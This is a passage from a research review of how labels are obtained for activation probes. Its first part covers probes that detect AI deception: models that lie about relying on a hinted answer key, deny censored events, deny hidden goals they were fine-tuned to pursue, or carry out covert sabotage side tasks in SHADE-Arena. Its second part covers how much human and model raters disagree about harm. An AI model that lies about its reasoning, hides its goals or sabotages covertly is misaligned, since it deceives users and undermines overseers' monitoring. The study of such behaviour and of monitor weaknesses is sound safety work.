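They elicited the models' beliefs beforehand for only one of their tests. For that test, they asked each model multiple-choice questions ten times with no hint, and kept a question only if all ten answers were the same. This removes most questions on which the model's answers vary. A question that the model answers the same way 90% of the time has a 35% chance of being kept (0.9¹⁰), and at 70% the chance is about 3%. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so the test can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

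The researchers then added a hint. One question asks how the Middle and Upper Palaeolithic differ, and Qwen3.5-397B had chosen C all ten times without the hint. When the hint said the answer key marked D as correct, the model argued for D without mentioning the key in its visible answer. The researchers removed its written reasoning, asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and filled in "Yes." The ten earlier answers show that this is false. When the hint pointed to C and the model answered C, the same "Yes" was true.

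This design partly avoids the problem of changed beliefs. Even if the hint had convinced the model that D was right, the model's claim that it would have chosen D unaided would still be false. However, a convinced model might sincerely believe that claim, and then it would not be knowingly saying something false. In this example, the model described C in its reasoning as a strong candidate for the "real" answer, so it probably knew the claim was false.

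The main probe, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call axial, is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC close to 1, as did a simple baseline, the probability the model gave to "No" relative to "Yes". The probe was less consistent at classifying replies than at ranking them. With a threshold set on separate data, it caught between 53% and 97% of the lies on the larger models and flagged at most 7% of honest replies.

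The labels may also partly overlap with whether an answer is wrong. If most of a model's consistent answers are correct, then most of the answers it switches to are wrong, so a probe that detects wrong answers would also score well. Testing questions that the model consistently gets wrong, with a hint pointing to the correct answer, would separate the two explanations for a high score.

### Keeping only the extreme cases

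Another test used 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Five Qwen models and Kimi K3, all developed in China, answered each question many times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled answers above 90 deceptive and answers below 10 honest, and left out the rest.

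The researchers did not elicit the models' beliefs for this test. The judge is instructed to assess whether an answer acknowledges what independent sources widely report, so a model that sincerely believed the official account would be labelled "deceptive". The instructions also count evasion as deception, but the paper defines deception as a knowing falsehood, which doesn't cover evasion. The strict cut-off reduces this mismatch, because scores above 90 are meant for flat denials of well-documented events or aggressive insistence on the official view.

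On the models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 when they read the answer followed by "Did you respond truthfully?" On the smallest Qwen model, the AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.80. At a fixed threshold, results differed greatly even between probes that ranked answers almost equally well. On Kimi K3, the axial probe caught every deceptive answer and the linear probe caught 17%.

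The researchers left 81% to 92% of each model's answers out of these scores. The judge rated 69% of Kimi K3's answers deceptive, but only 10.4% scored above 90. Even the paper's printed example of deception, an answer about Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections, scored 85 and would not have qualified.

Leaving out answers with middling scores can make a probe look much better than it would be in use. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Ten score above 90, five score below 10, and 85 fall in between, 45 of them above 50 and 40 below. Suppose the probe ranks the extreme answers perfectly against one another, ranks the middle answers against one another at chance, and ranks an extreme answer against a middle one correctly 80% of the time.

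| Pairs of deceptive and honest answers | Number | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| both extreme | 50 | 50 |
| one extreme, one middle | 625 | 500 |
| both middle | 1,800 | 900 |
| all | 2,475 | 1,450 |

The AUROC is 1 on the extreme answers and 0.59 on all answers. The real probes may do much better than this on the middle answers, but the published AUROC would be the same either way. For a monitor, a more useful result would be the probe's average score in each band of the judge's scores. A steady rise from band to band would suggest that the probe and the judge were responding to the same thing.

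The choice of questions could also have raised the AUROC. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could do well partly by detecting subjects on which the model tends to answer honestly. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would remove that advantage.

### When the probe and the label disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. It also denies having such a goal to free-tier customers, and in their case the denial is true. The probe separated the enterprise lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997, and it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. The judge labeled those free-tier denials as lies, probably wrongly, because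 it was given the model's goal but not the customer's tier.

The explanation is less certain for a model trained to give wrong answers to mathematics questions in English and to deny doing so. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it gives wrong answers when nothing in the conversation shows it doing so. After they added an example of the model answering a mathematics question wrongly, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

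The example may have reminded the model of its habit, as they suggest. But it also put evidence of the lie into the conversation, and most of the probe's training examples contained such evidence. A more expressive method that reads all the model's activations reached 0.80 without the example, so the probe may have missed some available information. If researchers accept a label when the probe's output matches it and doubt the model's belief when it doesn't, the test can no longer show that the probe is wrong. They need evidence about the belief that doesn't come from activations.

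The role-play problem also remains in their tests on AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks, their best probe detected a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to an outside account, with an AUROC of 0.987. But the system prompt tells the agent it is a penetration tester helping to test safety systems, so the agent may believe it is doing what its developers want. Once a step serves the side task, the label also covers every later step, even those that serve only the user's task. This result is good evidence that probes can detect instructed sabotage, but weaker evidence about agents that deceive unprompted.

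### Research on human lies

Psychologists have faced the same labelling problem for decades. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports on computer programs that classify written or transcribed human statements as truthful or deceptive. They combined the results of 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. With equal numbers of truths and lies, average accuracy was 74.4%.

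They also sorted the studies by how researchers knew who was lying. In some, researchers could check every statement, for example because participants described a video. In others, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply. In a third group, researchers inferred the labels from plausible outside evidence, such as court decisions. They then used a regression to estimate how accuracy varied with the type of label, adjusting for data source, classifier type, testing method and class balance.

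| How researchers knew who was lying | Predicted accuracy | Difference from checkable statements |
|---|---|---|
| They could check each statement | 82.2% | – |
| They assigned people to lie or tell the truth | 87.9% | +5.7 points |
| They inferred it from plausible evidence | 77.0% | −5.2 points |

Assigned labels resemble labels from an instruction pair because they record what someone was told to do. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assignment may separate truthful and deceptive accounts more cleanly. They also cite evidence that people include false details in truthful accounts and draw on real experiences when they lie, so an assigned label may fit a whole account but not each statement in it. The lower accuracy for inferred labels is consistent with more labelling errors. Accuracy can therefore be higher or lower when the evidence about who is lying is weaker, depending on why it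 is weaker.

These differences are associations, because the regression compares different studies, with different participants and tasks, and nobody relabelled the same statements in several ways. Its adjustments also fail for a fourth group of studies, whose labels are based on unreliable evidence such as people's impressions. The regression predicts 12.8% accuracy for that group, far below chance, and Loconte and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of these labels from that of the online data such studies use. Assigning studies to categories also required judgment, and in a trial on 42 reports, the reviewers' coding agreed 78% to 79% of the time.

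## How much raters disagree about harm

Raters often disagree about whether a text is harmful, even when it contains all the information they need to judge it. The studies that measure this disagreement compare labels and don't train probes. They can show how many labels would change with different raters, and whether the changes follow a pattern. This matters because scattered disagreement mostly shortens a difference-of-means direction, while disagreement over one recognisable kind of example can change where it points.

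### DICES and its three rater counts

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell a divided population from a careless rater. Aroyo and colleagues collected far more ratings for DICES. The larger of its two sets has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India who each rated only some of the conversations. The smaller set has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. Aroyo and colleagues aimed to divide these raters equally among 12 groups, formed by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups.

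Papers on the smaller set cite 123, 112 or 104 raters, depending on whom they exclude. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) dropped only the 11 who disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of conversations, which left 112. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used all 123. Each choice affects the result, since excluding people for disagreeing with the majority also removes some disagreement. The 104 raters are fairly balanced by race (25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial) but less so by age, with 49 in Generation Z.

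About 60% of the 104 raters' overall verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", and on 4% it was the reverse. This imbalance suggests that the experts had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. Switching from the raters' labels to the experts' would therefore move a probe's threshold, and it would also change the probe's direction if the additional unsafe conversations shared a feature, such as a topic.

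### One conversation and a model of all of them

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) begins with a conversation from the smaller set. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Only 36% of White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters, so whether the majority label was "unsafe" would depend on which of these two groups voted.

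These percentages are 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Randomly reassigning the 48 raters to groups of the same sizes would produce a gap at least this large about 2.5% of the time. If all 350 conversations divided raters this evenly, about nine would show such a gap by chance. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reply because of generations of racist violence against Black Americans. That is plausible, but they picked this conversation as an illustration, and we can't tell from it whether race predicts ratings in general.

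To find out, they fitted a multilevel model to both sets, with 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters. In simplified form, it predicts rater i's verdict on conversation j as

verdict = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here α is the overall average, αᵢ is how much stricter rater i is than average, and γⱼ is how unsafe conversation j seems to raters in general. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the effect of belonging to that group. ε is what the other terms don't explain.

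The αᵢ term keeps one unusual rater from looking like a group effect. Suppose one of the 23 Black raters calls almost everything unsafe. An ordinary regression would treat that person's 350 verdicts as independent evidence about Black raters. The multilevel model attributes most of the pattern to that one rater's strictness.

Race by itself made no clear difference to verdicts after accounting for the other variables, except in a mixed category of seven people. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. The severity of the conversation also affected some groups' verdicts more than others'. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would say "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations experts considered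 benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by 11 percentage points.

Some of these estimates rest on very few people, since the pool had only 10 Indigenous raters. Among raters with a high-school education or less, Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference. They also contradict themselves about age. In one passage they report that each older generation gave about 35% fewer "safe" verdicts, but in another they report that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

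The terms for individual raters and conversations alone explained 58.8% of the variance in verdicts. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The rater terms already accounted for any difference between groups in average strictness, so the small rise doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. Demographics and round alone explained 28%, but the largest differences were between rounds, so that figure doesn't isolate demographics either.

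### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of items on which two raters agree can be misleading when one label is common. If two raters each call 90% of prompts harmless and choose them at random, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

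In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. To create the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two replies, without a definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful (for instance, nonsensical) and 11.8% acceptable. A probe trained with every preferred reply labelled "harmless" would therefore learn from many mislabelled harmful examples.

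The auditors then labelled 400 conversations a second time and obtained a kappa of 0.50. In one round of labels, 184 conversations were unhelpful, 162 harmful and 54 acceptable. Two people assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree about 39% of the time (0.46² + 0.405² + 0.135²). A kappa of 0.50 therefore implies agreement on about 70% of conversations, which leaves roughly 120 with conflicting labels. In one of these, the model said it wouldn't support the Black Lives Matter movement and called for more careful thinking and less confrontation. One auditor considered this harmful and another acceptable.

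The category totals hardly changed between rounds, which Chehbouni and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. (The second set of totals contains an error, since it adds up to 413 instead of 400.) But a probe learns from the label on each example, and those labels can change even when the totals don't. The kappa measures how much the auditors agreed about their own three categories, not how often the original crowdworkers would have agreed.

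Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Xu and colleagues give an alpha of 0.24 for DICES, which means raters disagreed 76% as often as they would have by chance. Alpha can also be low when raters rarely disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) report political texts on which pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time but alpha was only 0.37. Few of the texts belonged to the category the coders were looking for, so they would have agreed on most of the texts by chance.

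### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge posts about their own group differently than outsiders do. It used 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women and Asian, Black and Jewish people. A language model wrote the posts, and GPT-4o added a comment before and after many of them. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post was to that group. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight sets of posts.

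Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. This figure alone doesn't show that group membership matters, because any two three-person panels will sometimes disagree. Suppose every post divides the population 75 to 25, and members and outsiders are equally likely to hold the minority view. A majority of a three-person panel will then hold the minority view 15.6% of the time, so two panels will disagree on about 26% of posts (2 × 0.156 × 0.844). To tell whether membership matters, we would need to compare the 27.5% with the rate for two panels from the same group.

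The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because if they were due to chance, each side would be stricter about equally often. Outsiders were stricter more often overall, particularly about posts that targeted women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed toxicity that Asian raters identified. Disagreements about posts targeting Latino, Mexican and Muslim people were more evenly balanced.

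Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's ratings as correct and describe outsiders' differing ratings as "amplified" or "missed" harm. This is a decision about whose view should count, and it can't be settled using the ratings. Replacing outsiders' labels with members' labels would move some posts about women into the harmless class and some posts about Asian people into the harmful class. Since posts about the same group share vocabulary, these changes could substantially change a probe's direction.

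### Which traits predict ratings

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose prompts for *PluriHarms* that were likely to divide people. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of these versions, nearly two-thirds of them from the three middle levels of harm. One hundred raters in the United States scored all 150 on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). Raters differed most on prompts in the middle-to-high range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. This selection makes PluriHarms useful for studying why raters disagree, but not for estimating how often they would disagree about ordinary prompts.

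Raters gave higher harm scores if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower scores. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict scores on their own. Some of these predicted scores in combination with the content of a prompt, but the effects were small. For example, the extra weight raters gave to harm to children varied with their race, sexual orientation and politics.

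| Predictors | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |

Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation, because most of it is between prompts. Even so, the shares for traits may be too high. The model that explained 6.9% had 24 predictors. Unlike the model Homan and colleagues used, it had no term for the individual rater, so it treated each person's 150 scores as separate evidence about that person's traits. If a fifth of the total variance came from some raters giving higher scores than others on average, then with 100 raters, 24 traits unrelated to harm would still explain about 24/99 of that fifth by chance, or nearly 5% of the total.

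### Language models as raters

Developers often use a language model to label training data, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their probe of high-stakes messages, and the labels depend on which model they use. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in BeaverTails. Even models from the same family disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues expect the figure to be higher for human raters, since earlier studies found that people disagree more than models do on safety tasks.

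In 2024, Movva and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, now an old model, could substitute for the DICES raters. They compared its ratings of the 350 conversations with the share of the 112 raters who called each one "unsafe". The correlation was 0.59, higher than the 0.51 for the median individual rater but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given seemingly innocuous advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. One was the conversation about tea for a cough, which 63% of raters called unsafe. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to object to a hateful remark. Because many of the disagreements involved advice, which is a recognisable kind of reply,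 a probe trained on GPT-4's labels could learn a different direction from one trained on the raters' majority labels.

In *StereoTales*, a broader comparison with newer models, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories and identified 1,580 pairs of characteristics that occurred together unusually often, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. The same models and 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated, from 1 to 5, whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. The Spearman correlation between the models' and people's average ratings, which measures how similarly they ranked the pairs, was 0.62.

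The models again differed from people on particular subjects. On average, they rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education and immigration status, among others, 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender 0.12 points more harmful. This pattern was similar across developers after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for how strict each model was overall, so combining labels from several models would not remove it. A different panel of people might produce a different pattern, however. About 90% of the panel was White, and Le Jeune and colleagues chose people from one country partly because they expected a global panel to disagree more.

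Nakamura and colleagues found that language models tend to disagree with people on the same texts that divide people. They independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 models labelled the same texts. They compared each model's labels with those of one of the three human coders, first on texts where the other two coders agreed and then on texts where they disagreed. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models matched the coder on about 89% of the texts the other two agreed on, but only 66% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

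These texts are about topics such as taxes and gun control, so the result may not extend to judgments of harm. If it does, we could infer little about a model's labels for disputed examples from its agreement with people on clear ones, such as those in McKenzie and colleagues' hand check of GPT-4o.

Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed with them more. Ambiguous instructions therefore probably caused much of the original disagreement. But the coders had written the new instructions and already labelled the texts once, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

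### Differences between groups and within them

Several studies find that demographics are weak predictors of how strict a rater is. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted multilevel models to several safety datasets. Adding demographics improved the fit in all but two, but it reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average. Most of the differences in strictness were therefore between people with the same recorded demographics. (Some datasets lacked information on ethnicity, which may have lowered the figure.)

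Movva and colleagues found that DICES raters' agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within demographic groups as across all raters. The correlation between a rater's scores and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender. No group agreed with GPT-4 significantly more or less than a random set of raters would, but the groups were so small that the test could have missed meaningful differences.

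Low agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether demographic differences cause raters to disagree. Xu and colleagues report a weak link between demographics and ratings in DICES, where alpha is 0.24, but a strong one in a large set of toxicity ratings, where alpha is almost the same at 0.27. Age was an especially strong predictor of the toxicity ratings.

Groups can also have the same average strictness and still disagree about particular subjects. Suppose Black raters are stricter than White raters about ten conversations on race, and White raters are stricter by the same amount about ten others. Their averages would be identical, and adding race to a model of overall strictness would explain nothing, yet this kind of disagreement can change a probe's direction. The weak overall effects are therefore compatible with the differences Suvarna and colleagues found between the ratings of group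 members and outsiders, which reversed depending on the group a post targeted. Models trained on separate groups' labels could also still differ on such subjects.

Much of the variation between raters is consistent and not just carelessness. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict that rater's scores on the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 25.4 when it had the panel's average scores instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether the rater tends to score high or low, but there would have been no improvement if raters had scored at random.

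Differences between individuals matter most when a dataset has few raters. When Movva and colleagues split their 112 raters at random into two halves, the halves' average verdicts had a correlation of 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated correlation of only about 0.50 between two panels of three raters from the same pool, and about 0.63 between two panels of five. A developer who replaced three raters with three others from that pool could therefore get noticeably different labels, even with the same instructions and demographic mix.

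## Models fitted to separate groups of raters

Some disagreement among raters is consistent, so researchers can train a separate model on each group's labels and compare the results. They have done this with simple rules about a text's content and with fine-tuned language models, but apparently not yet with probes on activations.

### A set of rules for each rater

Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each rater's safety labels. Each model takes as input a list of concepts found in a text, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition", rather than a language model's activations.

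The researchers built the list by having GPT-4o pick out the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related items, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder", which became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts, of which about ten apply to a typical text. The concepts record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so differences between two raters' models should reflect differences in how the raters judge the same content.

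Oesterling and colleagues fit two types of model, a logistic regression with no negative weights and a set of rules. In the regression, a concept can raise the predicted chance that a text is unsafe but cannot lower it. The rules fitted to GPT-4o's own labels classify a text as unsafe if it involves weaponry, or explosives, or both drug types and an exchange of goods, among other conditions.

They tested the method on five language models acting as raters. They summarise its accuracy as above 80%, but their detailed results range from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rules for Qwen3-4B were 73% accurate on BeaverTails but identified only 47% of the replies that model had called unsafe. Pairs of these raters disagreed on at most a fifth of the BeaverTails examples, so a fitted model often gets more examples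 wrong than two raters disagree on. A difference between two raters' fitted models is therefore weak evidence that the raters themselves differ.

Two further tests give better evidence. In the first, GPT-4o labelled texts while playing two raters, "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The model fitted to Alice's labels relied on drug concepts and ignored weapons, and the model fitted to Bob's did the reverse. In the second, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rater's model had relied on. The rater's new label matched the model's prediction for most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a note that the text was fiction.

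### Comparing demographic groups

For the smaller DICES set, Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts that also covers what the user and the chatbot do. They grouped raters by age, gender, education and race, fitted rules to each group's majority labels, and looked for rules that appeared in one group's model but not in another's.

The Millennial model had one such rule when compared with the model for Generation X and older. Under this rule, a conversation is unsafe if someone presents a false claim as true, the chatbot is kind and empathetic, and the chatbot changes the subject. The flat-earth conversation from the first section fits this rule. The rule describes a recognisable kind of reply, so disagreement of this sort could change a probe's direction. But because it has three conditions, the rule may apply to only a handful of the 350 conversations.

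To test whether such rules capture real disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues took the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe, and calculated the share that A's unique rules flagged but the shared rules did not. They conclude that the unique rules predict where groups disagree. But the measure doesn't count how often those rules also flag conversations on which the groups agree, so a rule that flagged everything could score well.

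The share was low for White raters. Oesterling and colleagues explain that these raters' unique rules were often another way of describing conversations that both groups judged alike. Two groups' rules can therefore look different but lead to the same judgments, just as two probes can have different directions but produce the same classifications.

Most groups also had rules for conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding under-represented groups' rules to the majority's model. Since a rule can only make a verdict stricter, adding these rules would help groups that want more caution but not a group that finds the majority too strict.

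Oesterling and colleagues checked the logistic regression models by refitting them 1,000 times on random samples of 80% of the training data. Most weights changed little, except for some in the models for racial groups. The check doesn't cover the rule models, which produced the flat-earth example, and it can't show whether a different set of Millennials would lead to the same rule. They don't claim a causal link between identity and safety values, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's decisions.

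We can't infer the angle between two groups' probes from these results. Activations may contain features that aren't on the concept list, such as tone, and a probe may miss a combination of concepts that a rule can express exactly.

### What a rater's background adds

A separate model for each group is useful only if group membership carries information about ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested whether language models predict people's ratings better when they have the raters' demographic details. They used DICES and two datasets of ratings for offensiveness, and treated each judgment as a sum:

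judgment = general view of the text + group's shift on that text + individual remainder

Prompted models predicted individual judgments with a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without the details and 58.8% when they had the details and reasoned about them. The benefit was clearer for averages, where the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for a group's average judgment and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all raters.

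Averaging across raters helps because it shrinks the individual remainder. A remainder with a variance of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the squared error for one rater but only 0.008 for the average of 25, so an improvement of 0.01 from knowing the group is much easier to see in the average. Similarly, a probe trained on one person's labels would mostly reflect that person, so a test of group differences needs many raters in each group.

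The group effects were small. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between ratings of the same text, and the maximum in DICES was 1.7%. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

Some of the improvement also had little to do with groups. The demographic details improved the models' estimates of how raters in general would judge a text, which shouldn't depend on whose details they are. Fewer than 10% of raters objected to 17% of the texts. Without the details, models predicted this for 37% of the texts, and with the details and explicit reasoning, they predicted it for 26%. The details therefore seem to have made the models less likely to predict that nearly all raters would agree.

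For probes, the important difference is whether a group judges a particular text more strictly or more leniently than it usually judges texts. Only prompted models that reasoned about the demographic details predicted this significantly better than chance, and by less than four percentage points. That result may reflect the information the models had about each group more than how much the groups differ.

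### Fine-tuning on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different groups' ratings and measured how the models then behaved. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts, using a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

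Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This is a difference in odds, so if half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

They then fine-tuned seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from each group. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), teaches a model to favour the higher-rated of two responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

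| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' ratings minus Black raters' | emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Conservative and Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. The two findings are compatible because DPO learns from comparisons between responses, which stay the same if a group scores every response a point higher.

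However, the groups mostly rated different responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who did the rating. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings for emotional awareness, spread over a pool of 1,761 responses. If Ali and colleagues drew an equal number of White participants' ratings at random, only about a third of the responses in one training set would also be in the other. Repeating the experiment on seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven were trained on the same ratings. A useful control would be to compare models trained on two random halves of the same group's ratings.

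The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect than the difference between men and women. The next table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the original models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
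| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is over twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data may also explain some of the differences. Raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity would leave about 260 of the 1,761.

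Averaging and majority voting both give one label per response, so the amount of data can't explain why averaging did better. Each response had only about three raters, who chose among five options, so there was often no majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one rater's rating.

Toxicity also fell more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by merging the five-point ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so people given only two options might have answered differently. All these results are based on GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings of the models, which don't measure how well the models captured each group's standard.

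### Political lean from truth labels

Truth labels can also affect how a model scores statements that political groups disagree about. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score text and help train other models, on four datasets of correct and incorrect statements or answers. They used base models of three sizes for each dataset. They then compared the scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements in 13,855 pairs matched by topic.

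In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score. This gap usually grew with model size. The direction of the gap also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on labour unions and right-leaning ones scoring higher on the death penalty and taxes.

Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the political lean. The first was political content in the training data, but less than about 2% of each dataset was political, and they removed that material before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared a style, which they checked by training a simple model on counts of short word sequences. The results suggested that style could explain the lean for the dataset of machine-written facts but not for the other three, so the cause of most of the lean remains unknown.

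The experiment shows that training a reward model on labels for uncontroversial facts can give it a consistent preference on disputed political statements. It doesn't compare labels from different political groups, because the labels came from answer keys. A truth probe trained on similar facts might also have such a preference, although fine-tuning a whole model can change much more than fitting a probe to fixed activations.

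### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have fitted activation probes to separate raters' or groups' labels for harm or truth. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works on modelling disagreement. They note that most methods for explaining language models give little insight into where differences between groups "are encoded in the model".

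The closest related work seems to be *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which trains a probe to predict how demographic groups answered survey questions. The probe uses the model's activations for each combination of group and question, and is tested on groups left out of training. But the survey answers are opinions rather than judgments of harm, and all groups share one probe.

In a direct test, both groups would label the same conversations, and the researchers would run each conversation through the model once. They would then fit one probe per group, using the same layer, token and fitting method, so that only the labels differed. The fitting method must match because different methods can find nearly perpendicular directions from the same labels, as in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. The groups should also have equal numbers of raters, because a majority vote among ten people is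 less stable than one among fifty.

The test then has to show that the cosine between the two probes is lower than it would be if the two groups shared a standard. Random directions are the wrong baseline. As *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 in models of this size, so even a cosine of 0.05 stands out. Probes fitted to two groups that agree about most conversations would easily exceed that.

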